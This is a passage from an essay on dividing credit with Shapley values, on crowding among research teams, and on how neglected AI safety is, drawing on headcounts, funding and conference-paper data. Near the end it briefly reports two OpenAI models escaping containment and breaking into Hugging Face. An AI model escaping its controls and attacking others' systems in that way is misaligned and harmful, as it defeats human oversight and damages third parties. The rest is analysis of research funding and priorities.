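| Company, researcher, funder | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Company, funder, researcher | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 23.3 | 23.3 | 53.3 |

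The counterfactual impacts of the researcher, the funder and the company are 20, 20 and 0. Without either the researcher or the funder, the total would fall to the 80 from the company's version, and without the company nothing would change. These impacts add up to 40, while the Shapley values add up to 100. They give the company more than half of the credit because it could have done most of the work alone, even if it never started.

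Shapley's method is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions. First, the shares add up to the total. Second, two parties who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares. Third, a party who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. Fourth, if the parties work on two separate projects, each party's share of the combined total is the sum of its shares in each project. Under this method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

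Sempere argues for Shapley values partly with examples in which counterfactual impact seems to lead people to worse choices. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both gifts. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of only 10. If each wants the largest counterfactual impact, they might therefore choose P and produce 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so the better plan also scores higher.

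Judging people by counterfactual impact can also excuse everyone when several people do the same harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. Suppose the first release does damage worth 10 million and the others make it no worse. Each of the ten can correctly say that the damage would have happened anyway. Shapley values split the damage equally, so each person gets −1 million.

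The Shapley value gives most of the credit for a job to the employer. Suppose an organisation has a post worth 100 and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero, since the organisation could hire another. The Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.3 for each applicant. Sempere takes this to suggest that much of a job's impact belongs to whoever created it.

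However, the shares depend on who counts as a separate party. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a small charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. If the state government counts as one party, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies, each of which is essential, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. The charity's work is the same in both cases, but its apparent cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

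### Dividing credit and deciding what to do

A Shapley value is a share of credit, so it doesn't always show which option leaves the world better off. In the example of the researcher, the funder and the company, suppose the researcher could leave to do a solo project worth 22 that nobody else would do. The company would then produce 80, for a total of 102 instead of 100. The researcher should leave, because 22 is more than the counterfactual impact of staying, which is 20. Comparing 22 with the researcher's Shapley value of 23.3 would wrongly favour staying.

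Recalculating the Shapley values with the solo project included requires knowing the best total that all the parties could achieve, so whoever does it must already have worked out that 102 is better than 100. A commenter on Manheim's essay similarly points out that Shapley values always add up to the total, so a group that wants to maximise their sum can maximise the total without calculating the shares.

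In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against dividing credit equally among everyone who contributes to an outcome. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) retells one of his cases. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join a mission, but one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty others alone. If the rescuers divide the credit equally, joining is worth 25 lives to the fourth rescuer and going elsewhere is worth 50. Yet if the other three are going to join, the fourth should join too, because that saves 100 people instead of 50.

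The Shapley value does better than equal division here. It takes into account the fourth rescuer's option of saving fifty people alone, giving that rescuer a value of 62.5 and each of the others 12.5. But the fourth rescuer's value is 62.5 whether they join or not, because it depends only on what each group could have done. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to divide a reward afterwards, but it doesn't help the rescuer choose where to go.

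The right answer for Alice and Bob depends on what they already know. If Bob has paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, Alice should complete P, which adds 15, rather than fund Q, which adds 10. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), David Manheim accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that people should apply Shapley values only while the other parties' decisions are still "live". Bob's decision is no longer live once his gift is fixed, so Alice should take it as given when she chooses.

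If neither has paid, counterfactual reasoning alone may not get them to the better plan. If each is sure the other will give to P, each does the most good by giving to P as well. Both donors can therefore predict each other correctly and still end up with 15 rather than 20, so *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* goes too far in maintaining that apparent counterexamples like this disappear once people think carefully about the counterfactuals. The donors need to talk to each other. If Alice rings Bob and they agree to fund Q and R, her call has a counterfactual impact of 5.

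One reader of that essay replied that the philosopher Leif Wenar, whom it criticised, was discussing how to assign credit, whereas Parfit was discussing how to decide what to do. This distinction seems the right basis for keeping both measures. A prize committee or a funder reviewing past work may have good reason to want shares of credit that add up to 100%. Someone deciding whether to join an organisation should compare what would happen if they did and if they didn't.

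### Progress that comes in lumps

Calculating a Shapley value takes a lot of information. The number of orders in which parties can join rises from six for three parties to more than 3.6 million for ten, and somebody has to estimate what each of the 1,023 groups that ten parties could form would achieve. Charity evaluators usually take the much easier approach of looking at how much good an organisation has done per dollar and assuming that the next dollar will do about as much, until the organisation has all the money it can use.

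Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". It works well enough for bed nets, because one more net does roughly as much good as the last. But it fails in their example of a farmer who needs to clear her field of rocks that each take two people to lift. The first worker moves nothing. If the farmer assumed that a second would do no better, she would never hire one, and the rocks would stay.

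The farmer can avoid the mistake because she knows that two people can lift the rock. Campaigns against harmful customs are harder to judge. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry while everyone else kept to the custom. Once a large enough minority stopped, the practice ended within a generation. The first families to stop suffered badly for it and changed little. Shortly before the campaign succeeded, an evaluator looking only at past results would have advised donors to stop funding it.

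Côté and Steuwer argue that Shapley values don't solve the evaluator's problem here, because nobody knows in advance how many families have to stop. Evidence from other campaigns may not help much either, since customs and countries differ. They conclude that evaluators should admit they can't identify the best charities as precisely as they would like.

Their argument is a strong reason not to predict the next result from the last, but it doesn't show that the definition of counterfactual impact is wrong. If a campaign needs somewhere between 1 and 1,000 supporters and every number is equally likely, each new supporter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one who makes it succeed, and that chance can be very valuable. Côté and Steuwer would reply that a campaigner rarely has grounds for assuming that every number is equally likely, and that the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

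In AI safety, judging a group by its past results is hardest when it works on laws and treaties. A group might spend five years on a bill that would make companies test their models, and then lose by one vote. It would have passed no laws, although another year of campaigning might have an excellent chance of success. Another group might have the same record because its bill never had any support. A donor would do better to ask each group how many votes it has than to divide its past results by its budget.

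### Rivals who make each other redundant

Manheim worries that counterfactual reasoning makes altruists compete when they should cooperate. In December 2020, Western governments approved COVID vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. In hindsight each vaccine seems to have had little counterfactual value, because the world would have had the other two, yet the three successful teams surely achieved something.

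Part of the answer is that no team knew in advance whether the others would succeed. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance, a given team had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Manheim objects that these chances add up to only 37.5%, while the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. If success were worth three times what a team costs, each team's expected counterfactual value would be only 0.375 times its cost, and each might decide not to start. There might then be no vaccine, even though one team working alone would have had an expected value of 1.5 times its cost.

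Toby Crisford replied that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might drop out for the same reason, a team's chance of making the difference is higher. Groups that share a goal can also talk to each other and agree how many should try.

In Crisford's example, success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. With one team, the expected value after costs is 4 − 2 = 2. With two teams it is 6 − 4 = 2, and with three it is 7 − 6 = 1. If two teams are already at work, the third has a counterfactual impact of −1 and should do something else. With three teams, each team's Shapley value after costs is 1/3. If every team joined whenever its Shapley value was above zero, all three would join and produce 1 instead of 2. Vasco Grilo pointed out that a positive Shapley value only means joining is better than doing nothing, and that a team should compare joining with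 its other options.

During the exchange, Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but thought that telling people to model counterfactuals better did not help them work out how to cooperate. Manheim was mainly concerned with large funders who deal with each other year after year. GiveWell had looked at whether its malaria grants would lead the Global Fund and the American government's malaria programme to spend less. Manheim thought effective altruists were wrong to try to get others to pay first, because effective altruists had become a large enough group for other funders to change their plans in response.

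GiveWell's question is still sensible, because a gift does less good than it seems if it pushes another donor's money into something useless. But if a funder always waits for others to pay, they may start waiting too. The funder's counterfactual impact then includes how its policy changes what the others do next year, which is easy to miss when it considers one grant at a time.

### How crowding depends on difficulty

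The vaccine teams are a small case of a model that links counterfactual impact to neglectedness. Suppose N teams work independently on a problem worth V, and each has a chance p of solving it. A team makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other N − 1 teams all fail, so its expected counterfactual impact is V × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1). Grilo's comments on Manheim's essay derive this along with the Shapley value, which is the chance that at least one team succeeds, times V, divided by N. Leaving costs aside, the results for an easy problem and a hard one are:

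| Chance per team | Teams | Chance that someone succeeds | One team's counterfactual impact | One team's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 0.1V | 0.1V |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 0.039V | 0.065V |
| 0.1 | 50 | 99.5% | 0.0006V | 0.020V |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001V | 0.001V |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.00099V | 0.0010V |
| 0.001 | 50 | 4.9% | 0.00095V | 0.00098V |

On the easy problem, going from one team to 50 makes each team's counterfactual impact about 175 times smaller, because another team will almost certainly succeed. On the hard problem, the same increase reduces it by only 5%, because all 50 teams will probably fail. As a rough guide, crowding starts to matter a lot when N approaches 1/p, which is 10 teams for the easy problem and 1,000 for the hard one.

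The logarithmic model behind the usual case for neglectedness would make each team's contribution a fiftieth as large in both cases. That greatly overstates the contribution on the easy problem and greatly understates it on the hard one. A headcount can therefore mislead newcomers unless they also consider how likely the people already working on the problem are to succeed.

A hard problem is still a poor choice if an equally valuable easy one has few people on it. With 10 teams on each, a team on the easy problem adds about 39 times as much as a team on the hard one. The two are about equal with 45 teams on each, and with 50 a team on the hard problem adds more. Choosing between them requires an estimate of p, which nobody can make with much confidence for most problems in AI safety.

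The model simplifies by treating each problem as either solved or unsolved and by assuming that the other teams carry on as before when a new one joins. It also ignores timing. A team that succeeds alongside several others may still have been first, and so have brought the solution forward by however much longer the next team would have taken.

The assumption of independence matters most. Teams that read the same papers and use the same methods tend to fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, ten teams rely on one approach with a 10% chance of working, and it works for all of them or for none. Together they have a 10% chance of success, instead of the 65% they would have if they were independent, and an eleventh team with the same approach adds nothing. An eleventh team with a different approach and an independent 10% chance adds 0.09V. If the first ten had been independent, it would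 have added only 0.035V.

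## How neglected AI safety is, as a whole and by research area

Applying the formula to AI safety requires an estimate of how much work is already being done. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full time at AI safety organisations. Figures in *AI safety*, a web page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, imply about 56,000 articles on the subject between 2019 and 2024. Those 1,100 people could not have written nearly that many, but both figures may be roughly right, because the article count includes work by a great many academics with no connection to those organisations.

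### People at safety organisations

The 2025 estimate is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each of which is the work of one person employed full time. Its author used Google's Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then went through their websites. The final list had about 70 organisations doing technical research and about 45 doing governance, policy or advocacy. The author had made a similar estimate in 2022:

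| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The author also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got slower growth, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. The curves assume that every organisation has had its present staff since the year it was founded, so they show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it had just opened. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. A reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, and the author agreed that the curve's figure of about 50 was too high.

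The fivefold rise in governance work may be partly due to a more thorough search, but there is some separate evidence that the growth was real. In 2022 the author found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and calls the results intuitive guesses. It estimates that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) has 50 technical safety staff, Anthropic 40, DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Some readers thought the companies' figures were much too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at over 40. The author had counted only teams that worked on safety full time, and accepted that many other employees might spend part of their time on it.

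Some of the guesses are probably too high. The list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

The list probably omits more people at universities than anywhere else. When I add up its rows, university groups account for only about 130 of the 600 technical FTEs.

A technical safety researcher in academia responded to a count of people working in AI safety by saying that many colleagues did the same work without belonging to any group with "AI safety" in its name. The count's author agreed that it measures people at safety organisations. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the same author suspects that the number of safety researchers in academia has grown faster than the number at new organisations.

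Another reader tried to estimate the undercount. In 2022 the author had thought that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 had risen above 100. The reader reasoned that if the author keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the latest figure of 600 technical researchers is probably also too low, perhaps by 50–100%, which would put the total at 900 to 1,200. However, part of the revision came from the new assumption that organisations never change size, rather than from finding missing people. The upper end of that range therefore looks too high, at least for the kinds of organisation on the list.

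Nobody appears to have published a full count since. If the fitted growth rates held for another year, the total would be about 1,400 in late 2026. The field may have grown faster, because its training fellowships projected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates for 2026 alone. Most fellowships last a few months, though, and many fellows will not find a permanent job in the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from AI companies' staffing that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which carries a few hundred passengers. 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand is much higher, but it covers work on major AI risks in general.

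Technical safety may still be growing more slowly than the rest of AI research. One reader of the 2025 count estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety researchers became a smaller share of all AI researchers even though their number doubled.

### Money for safety and money for AI

The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals double-count some money because a few of the funders give to each other. They also leave some out, since the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it has made public.

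Governments now also fund a good deal of safety work. Britain spends about £50 million a year on its AI Security Institute, and Canada has promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. Investors have put about $268 million into companies that sell safety or security products, such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability. None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

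Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide for the year, more than 500 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety. The ratio for 2025 is similar, counting only the $285.9 billion of American private investment reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

This comparison is less informative than it looks. Most of the trillion dollars pays for data centres and the equipment in them, whereas safety grants mostly pay people. More importantly, the formula for neglectedness doesn't include the industry's spending, because building another data centre doesn't use up any of the best safety work. A larger industry may make the problem more important or leave less time to solve it, but neglectedness depends on how much is spent on safety. If that spending triples, as it may between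 2025 and 2026, the next dollar does about a third as much good under the logarithmic model.

Funding also varies greatly between countries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work in China has almost no funding, although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese law requires charities to operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard to support an independent organisation. Graduates who care about AI risk can choose between poorly funded doctoral study and a handful of jobs. Yet Chinese researchers contributed to 6,772 of the articles that ETO counted, or 12% of the total, and their annual output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024. American output was larger, at 11,829 articles, but grew by only 66%. AI safety in China therefore looks extremely neglected when judged by grants, even though its paper output makes it look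 like one of the fastest-growing fields in the world's second-largest research system.

### Papers at the main conferences

In 2026 a small team with a grant from BlueDot Impact classified every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers and put each into one of four groups. One group was for safety in the sense of misalignment and risks from frontier models. The others were for truthfulness, reliability and explanation; for ethics and fairness; and for general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety group:

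| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, but safety's share of their papers still rose about 25-fold. Some of the increase may come from changes in vocabulary, such as researchers starting to describe the same robustness work as "safety", but this is unlikely to explain most of it.

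The team then searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a connection to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one. The number of papers with a connection grew 30-fold between those years, while the number with no visible connection grew about 200-fold. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of the connections. Counting those would raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%.

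These conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions, and much safety research is never submitted to them. Researchers often publish preprints, reports or blog posts instead. A keyword search found 351 safety preprints from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, about five times the number of conference papers for 2025. The team did not measure how much each paper would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because it found that language models estimated this poorly.

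The definition of safety research affects the count even more than the choice of conferences. ETO counts about 100 times as many safety articles for 2019 to 2024 as the three conferences have safety papers. It covers far more venues, but it also uses its own definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that no authoritative definition of AI safety research existed, so analysts wrote one, labelled a set of articles by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. Someone worried about human extinction would probably exclude many of the articles this classifier selects.

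### The academics outside the count

Gavin Leech wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* in 2020, when the three conferences accepted only 26 safety papers. To include the academics whom earlier counts had left out, he estimated the share of academic AI research that would help with the control of very advanced AI as:

safety-relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps make today's systems safe. S is the share that aims directly at the safety of today's systems. SL is the part of this short-term safety work (CS and S) that will also help with much more advanced systems.

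Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The first term is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4%, and the second is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%, so 0.6% of academic AI research is relevant. If there are 90,000 academics, which is within Leech's range, that is the work of 540 people. Leech's 80% discount for work aimed at other problems leaves the equivalent of 108 specialists. A literature review he cites found about 110 researchers publishing on AI safety in 2019, so in this example academia would roughly double the field.

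The answer depends heavily on SL, which multiplies both terms. The academics are equivalent to 11 specialists if 1% of short-term safety work carries over to advanced systems, and to 324 if 30% does. Nobody in 2020 had a good way to measure this share, and Leech acknowledged that it could be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris was the commenter who wanted a steeper discount and credited specialists with about 70% of the value. By his estimate, the 540 academics in the example would be worth only about 47 specialists, which implies a discount of 91% instead of 80%. He also pointed to Leech's own list of achievements, which included nine academic contributions from about two decades, among them inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Leech thought two pieces of specialist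 work from 2019 alone were more significant than any of the nine.

Benjamin Todd accepted the main point but replied that most causes have academics working in adjacent fields. Another commenter said it would be odd to stop calling animal welfare neglected because so many biologists study animals. If adjacent research doubles the effective size of every field, the ranking of causes stays the same. AI safety falls in the ranking only if it benefits more from adjacent research than other causes do. Todd thought it probably does compared with climate change, but perhaps not compared with very small fields.

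Leech answered that the absolute amount of help still matters to people inside the field, who need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. The conference data support his prediction that academia might eventually do far more safety research than effective altruists. By 2026, about five in six safety papers at the main conferences had no visible connection to the field's organisations or funders.

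The data don't settle how much of the field's value comes from outside the organisations. In 2026, 804 papers came from outside them and 150 from inside. If each outside paper is worth a fifth of an inside one, in line with Leech's discount, outsiders contributed slightly more than half of the total value. But that discount was meant for research on other subjects, so it may be too large for papers that are already about safety. For insiders to have contributed 70%, as Shlegeris estimated for an earlier period, each of their papers would have to be worth about 12 outside papers on average. That is possible, since a few papers usually matter far more than the rest. The comparison also understates the organisations' share, because they do much of their work outside conferences.

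*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives some support to the sceptics. Its author, a former trader who was new to the field, started with about 350 safety papers, found roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude pick out and summarise the ones about safety. The resulting database held nearly 4,000 papers. The author thinks most of them are not substantive, because academics advance by publishing new results that colleagues will cite, whether or not those results make a catastrophe less likely. This is one person's impression, and the author did not compare academic papers with those from safety organisations.

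It seems reasonable to treat the effective field as about twice the size of the specialist count, which halves the estimated value of one more person under the logarithmic model. A factor of two is small compared with the differences in importance between causes, so academic work gives little reason to abandon AI safety as a whole, though it gives specialists more reason to avoid the topics academics have taken up.

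### Critch's forecasts

Andrew Critch, who had spent two years writing about research on existential risk from AI, scored ten research areas in 2020. He gave each a mark out of ten for how much it would help to prevent an existential catastrophe, and three marks for how neglected it was in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He described the scores as entirely subjective:

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
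|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
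| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected every area to become less neglected, and the ones with commercial uses to change most. He expected companies to pay for robustness because they can't sell a product that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Preference learning would get more attention because advertisers had long wanted to learn people's preferences, and interpretability would become essential to companies that needed to understand their own products. He was less hopeful about side effects that arise when several AI systems interact, because it is hard to punish harm by law when nobody in particular has caused it.

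His neglect scores partly reflect how important he thought an area was. On size alone, he would have given human-robot interaction 3 out of 10 for 2020, but he gave it 4 because he wanted all AI research to move in that direction. Multiplying his neglect scores by his helpfulness scores would therefore count some of an area's importance twice.

Critch expected the neglect score for interpretability to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, and most of that fall seems to have happened already. Interpretability is the largest subfield in the conference data, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and the annual number of preprints on understanding models' internal workings rose about nineteenfold between 2020 and 2025.

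Preference learning also developed as he expected. RLHF is a form of it, and preprints on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Alignment training, the conference category that includes much of this research, has 457 papers, more than any other subfield except interpretability.

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. Critch thought that about half the world's progress in it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and expected the area's neglect score to fall only from 8 to 7. The conference data include just 27 papers on agent foundations. The Institute turned from technical research to communication and policy in 2024, and the organisations that the 2025 field count still lists under agent foundations have only 8 FTEs. The area may well be more neglected now than when Critch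 scored it.

### Few papers, many people

Comparing the conference data with *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows how poorly papers can track the number of people in an area:

| Area | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | FTEs at listed organisations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 122 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 11 |
| Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting | 34 | about 500 |
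| Agent foundations | 27 | 8 |
| AI control | 9 | 11 |

Governance has nearly half of the field's staff but hardly any of its conference papers, because people who write for ministers and regulators have little reason to submit to machine-learning conferences. Evaluations have almost as many staff as interpretability but a twelfth as many papers. Teams at the AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR test particular models, and a report on one model's abilities may be more useful to a government or company than to a conference.

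The staff figures are rough too, because the count puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers appear under interpretability, although the company also published some of the best-known studies of "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The conference data include only five papers on model organisms. The classifier gave each paper one topic, so it may have put similar studies under scheming and deception, which has 34 papers.

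New areas such as AI control also take time to reach conferences. Control develops safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. Redwood Research, the nonprofit most associated with it, set out a formal research agenda only in 2023. But control looks small by both measures, with nine papers and 11 FTEs, so there is a stronger case for calling it neglected than for calling evaluations neglected. Both figures would still leave out researchers at AI companies and government institutes who work on control if their employer is listed under another heading and they publish elsewhere.

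Grant totals can be just as misleading. One database of funding up to mid-2026 lists about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability and about $97 million for evaluations. Those figures could lead a donor to think interpretability was short of money, even though Goodfire raised $50 million from investors and Anthropic pays for its own interpretability team. Philanthropists may have given so little partly because others were paying.

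It is especially hard to find out what AI companies leave undone. In *How much of AI labs research is safety* (2026), Lennart Finke tried to measure how much of their published research was about safety by having a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. That share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

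One reader pointed out that the analysis missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which had more than a dozen posts on safety. Another objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't work out what fraction of all their research is on safety. Finke had already suggested that Anthropic might simply be writing more about its products. These are good reasons not to treat the trend as a change in effort. A donor interested in one topic would learn more by asking researchers at the companies what they have stopped working on.

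### What people now call neglected

As more people have taken up the main technical topics, some effective altruists have turned to questions that a standard list of safety research leaves out. In 2025 William MacAskill urged them to work on AI welfare, the character companies give their models, persuasion by AI, the concentration of power, and the governance of space. The conference classification has a category for only one of these, AI welfare, and it contains two papers. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists would do much of this work, so machine-learning conferences are the wrong place to look for it. AI welfare has some dedicated funding. It is one of the main interests of Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that the *AI safety funder bulletin* projects will give $100 million in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy has a fund for digital minds.

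Suffering risks are possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale, which some people consider worse than extinction. People who worry about these risks argue that nearly all AI safety work aims to prevent extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which specialises in suffering risks, has only five full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 count.

In a forum discussion of this claim, one participant replied that researchers who cared only about suffering risks would do much the same technical work as everyone else, since they also need to know how to control an AI system's goals. If so, the thousand or so people elsewhere in the field are already contributing, and the area is far less neglected than it looks. Others thought such researchers would spend more time on conflict between AI systems, and on the danger that an almost successful attempt at alignment could turn out worse than a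 complete failure. If they are right, additional ordinary alignment research might even increase the risk. People who agree on how many researchers are in the field may therefore still disagree about how neglected suffering risks are, because they disagree about which research helps.

AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* rejects the case for AI existential risk but agrees that societies spend far too little on resilience to catastrophes. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. The essay argues that cybersecurity is in a worse state because its practitioners have no tradition of estimating the losses from a catastrophic attack.

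Biological risk is less neglected than it looks from the conference data, which include only three papers on it. Many public-health agencies and researchers already work on preventing pandemics, and better ventilation or faster vaccines would help whether or not AI helped design the pathogen. Counting only AI safety researchers would miss nearly all of that work.

How much a gap matters also depends on whether work in other areas can compensate for it. One commenter on the 2020 essay about academia pointed out that two approaches to the same task can substitute for each other, so if one succeeds, it does no harm that few people tried the other. But a system may need both good aims and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, and success at one will not make up for failure at the other. If 600 people work on aims and six on robustness, slow progress on robustness may limit what the whole field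 can achieve, and a seventh person there could contribute far more than a 601st working on aims.

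## The argument that new safety work replaces work that would be done anyway

A headcount shows who works on a topic now, but not who would take over if they stopped. In much of AI safety, an AI company might. A model that lies to customers or breaks into other firms' computers is bad for business, so its developer has commercial reasons to fix it. In 2026 some effective altruists argued that a lot of safety work therefore achieves almost nothing. Their argument has four steps:

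1. AI companies fund safety work until another dollar of it earns them no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable.
2. Much of what outsiders do is work that the companies would otherwise fund.
3. When outsiders do that work, the companies do less of it.
4. So the outsiders add little to the total.

Suppose a company could pay for four safety jobs that cost $10 million each and would save it $30 million, $20 million, $12 million and $8 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Each $10 million spent on capabilities earns $11 million, so the company pays for the first three safety jobs. If a nonprofit does the job that saves $30 million and publishes the results, the company pays for only two. The total is still three, and the company has an extra $10 million for capabilities. If the nonprofit does the job that saves $8 million instead, the total rises to four.

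People who make this argument consider the extra money for capabilities a minor harm, because companies' safety budgets are small. They apply the same reasoning to someone who joins a company's safety team to train models not to take harmful actions, since the company would pay somebody else to do the job if that person turned it down.

They also think the argument used to be much weaker. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to fund work relevant to existential risk, so outside work mostly added to the total. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. After that, every AI company could see how much a badly behaved agent might harm its business.

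### How much companies would have to cut back

Let s be the amount of safety work that companies drop for each unit that outsiders do. Ten units of outside work add 10(1 − s) units to the total, which is 5 if s is 0.5 and 1 if s is 0.9. The argument holds only if s is close to 1 and most outside work is the kind that companies would fund. If only 40% is of that kind, and companies drop 0.8 units for each unit of it, ten units still add 10 − 4 × 0.8 = 6.8.

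Economists have studied the same problem in public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) that a small redistribution of wealth among the people who contribute to a public good leaves the total unchanged. Suppose a government taxes an AI company $10 million and spends the money on exactly the safety work that the company was funding. The company can restore the outcome it chose before the tax by cutting its own safety budget by $10 million. It still prefers that outcome, so it will make the cut, and s is 1. If the company had been spending only $4 million on safety, it could cut only $4 million, and the total would rise by $6 million.

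Philanthropists' money differs from the tax because it doesn't come from the company. A $10 million grant for the same work in effect makes the company $10 million richer. If the company puts 20% of any extra money into safety, it wants $2 million more safety work than before, so it cuts its own safety spending by $8 million and s is 0.8. In the example of the four jobs, crowding out was complete only because each dollar spent on capabilities always earned the same return. If that return falls as spending rises, the company will put some of the saved money back into safety.

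Crowding out is also weaker when contributors care about who does the work. The lecture notes *7 Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give the examples of people who get a "warm glow" from giving and people who benefit more from their own contributions than from anyone else's. Both cases fit AI companies to some extent. A company's own safety team helps it reassure customers and regulators, and can study its unreleased models, which outsiders usually can't. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, exactly, or more than one for one. Economic theory therefore allows almost any value of s, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI companies.

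### What the companies pay for

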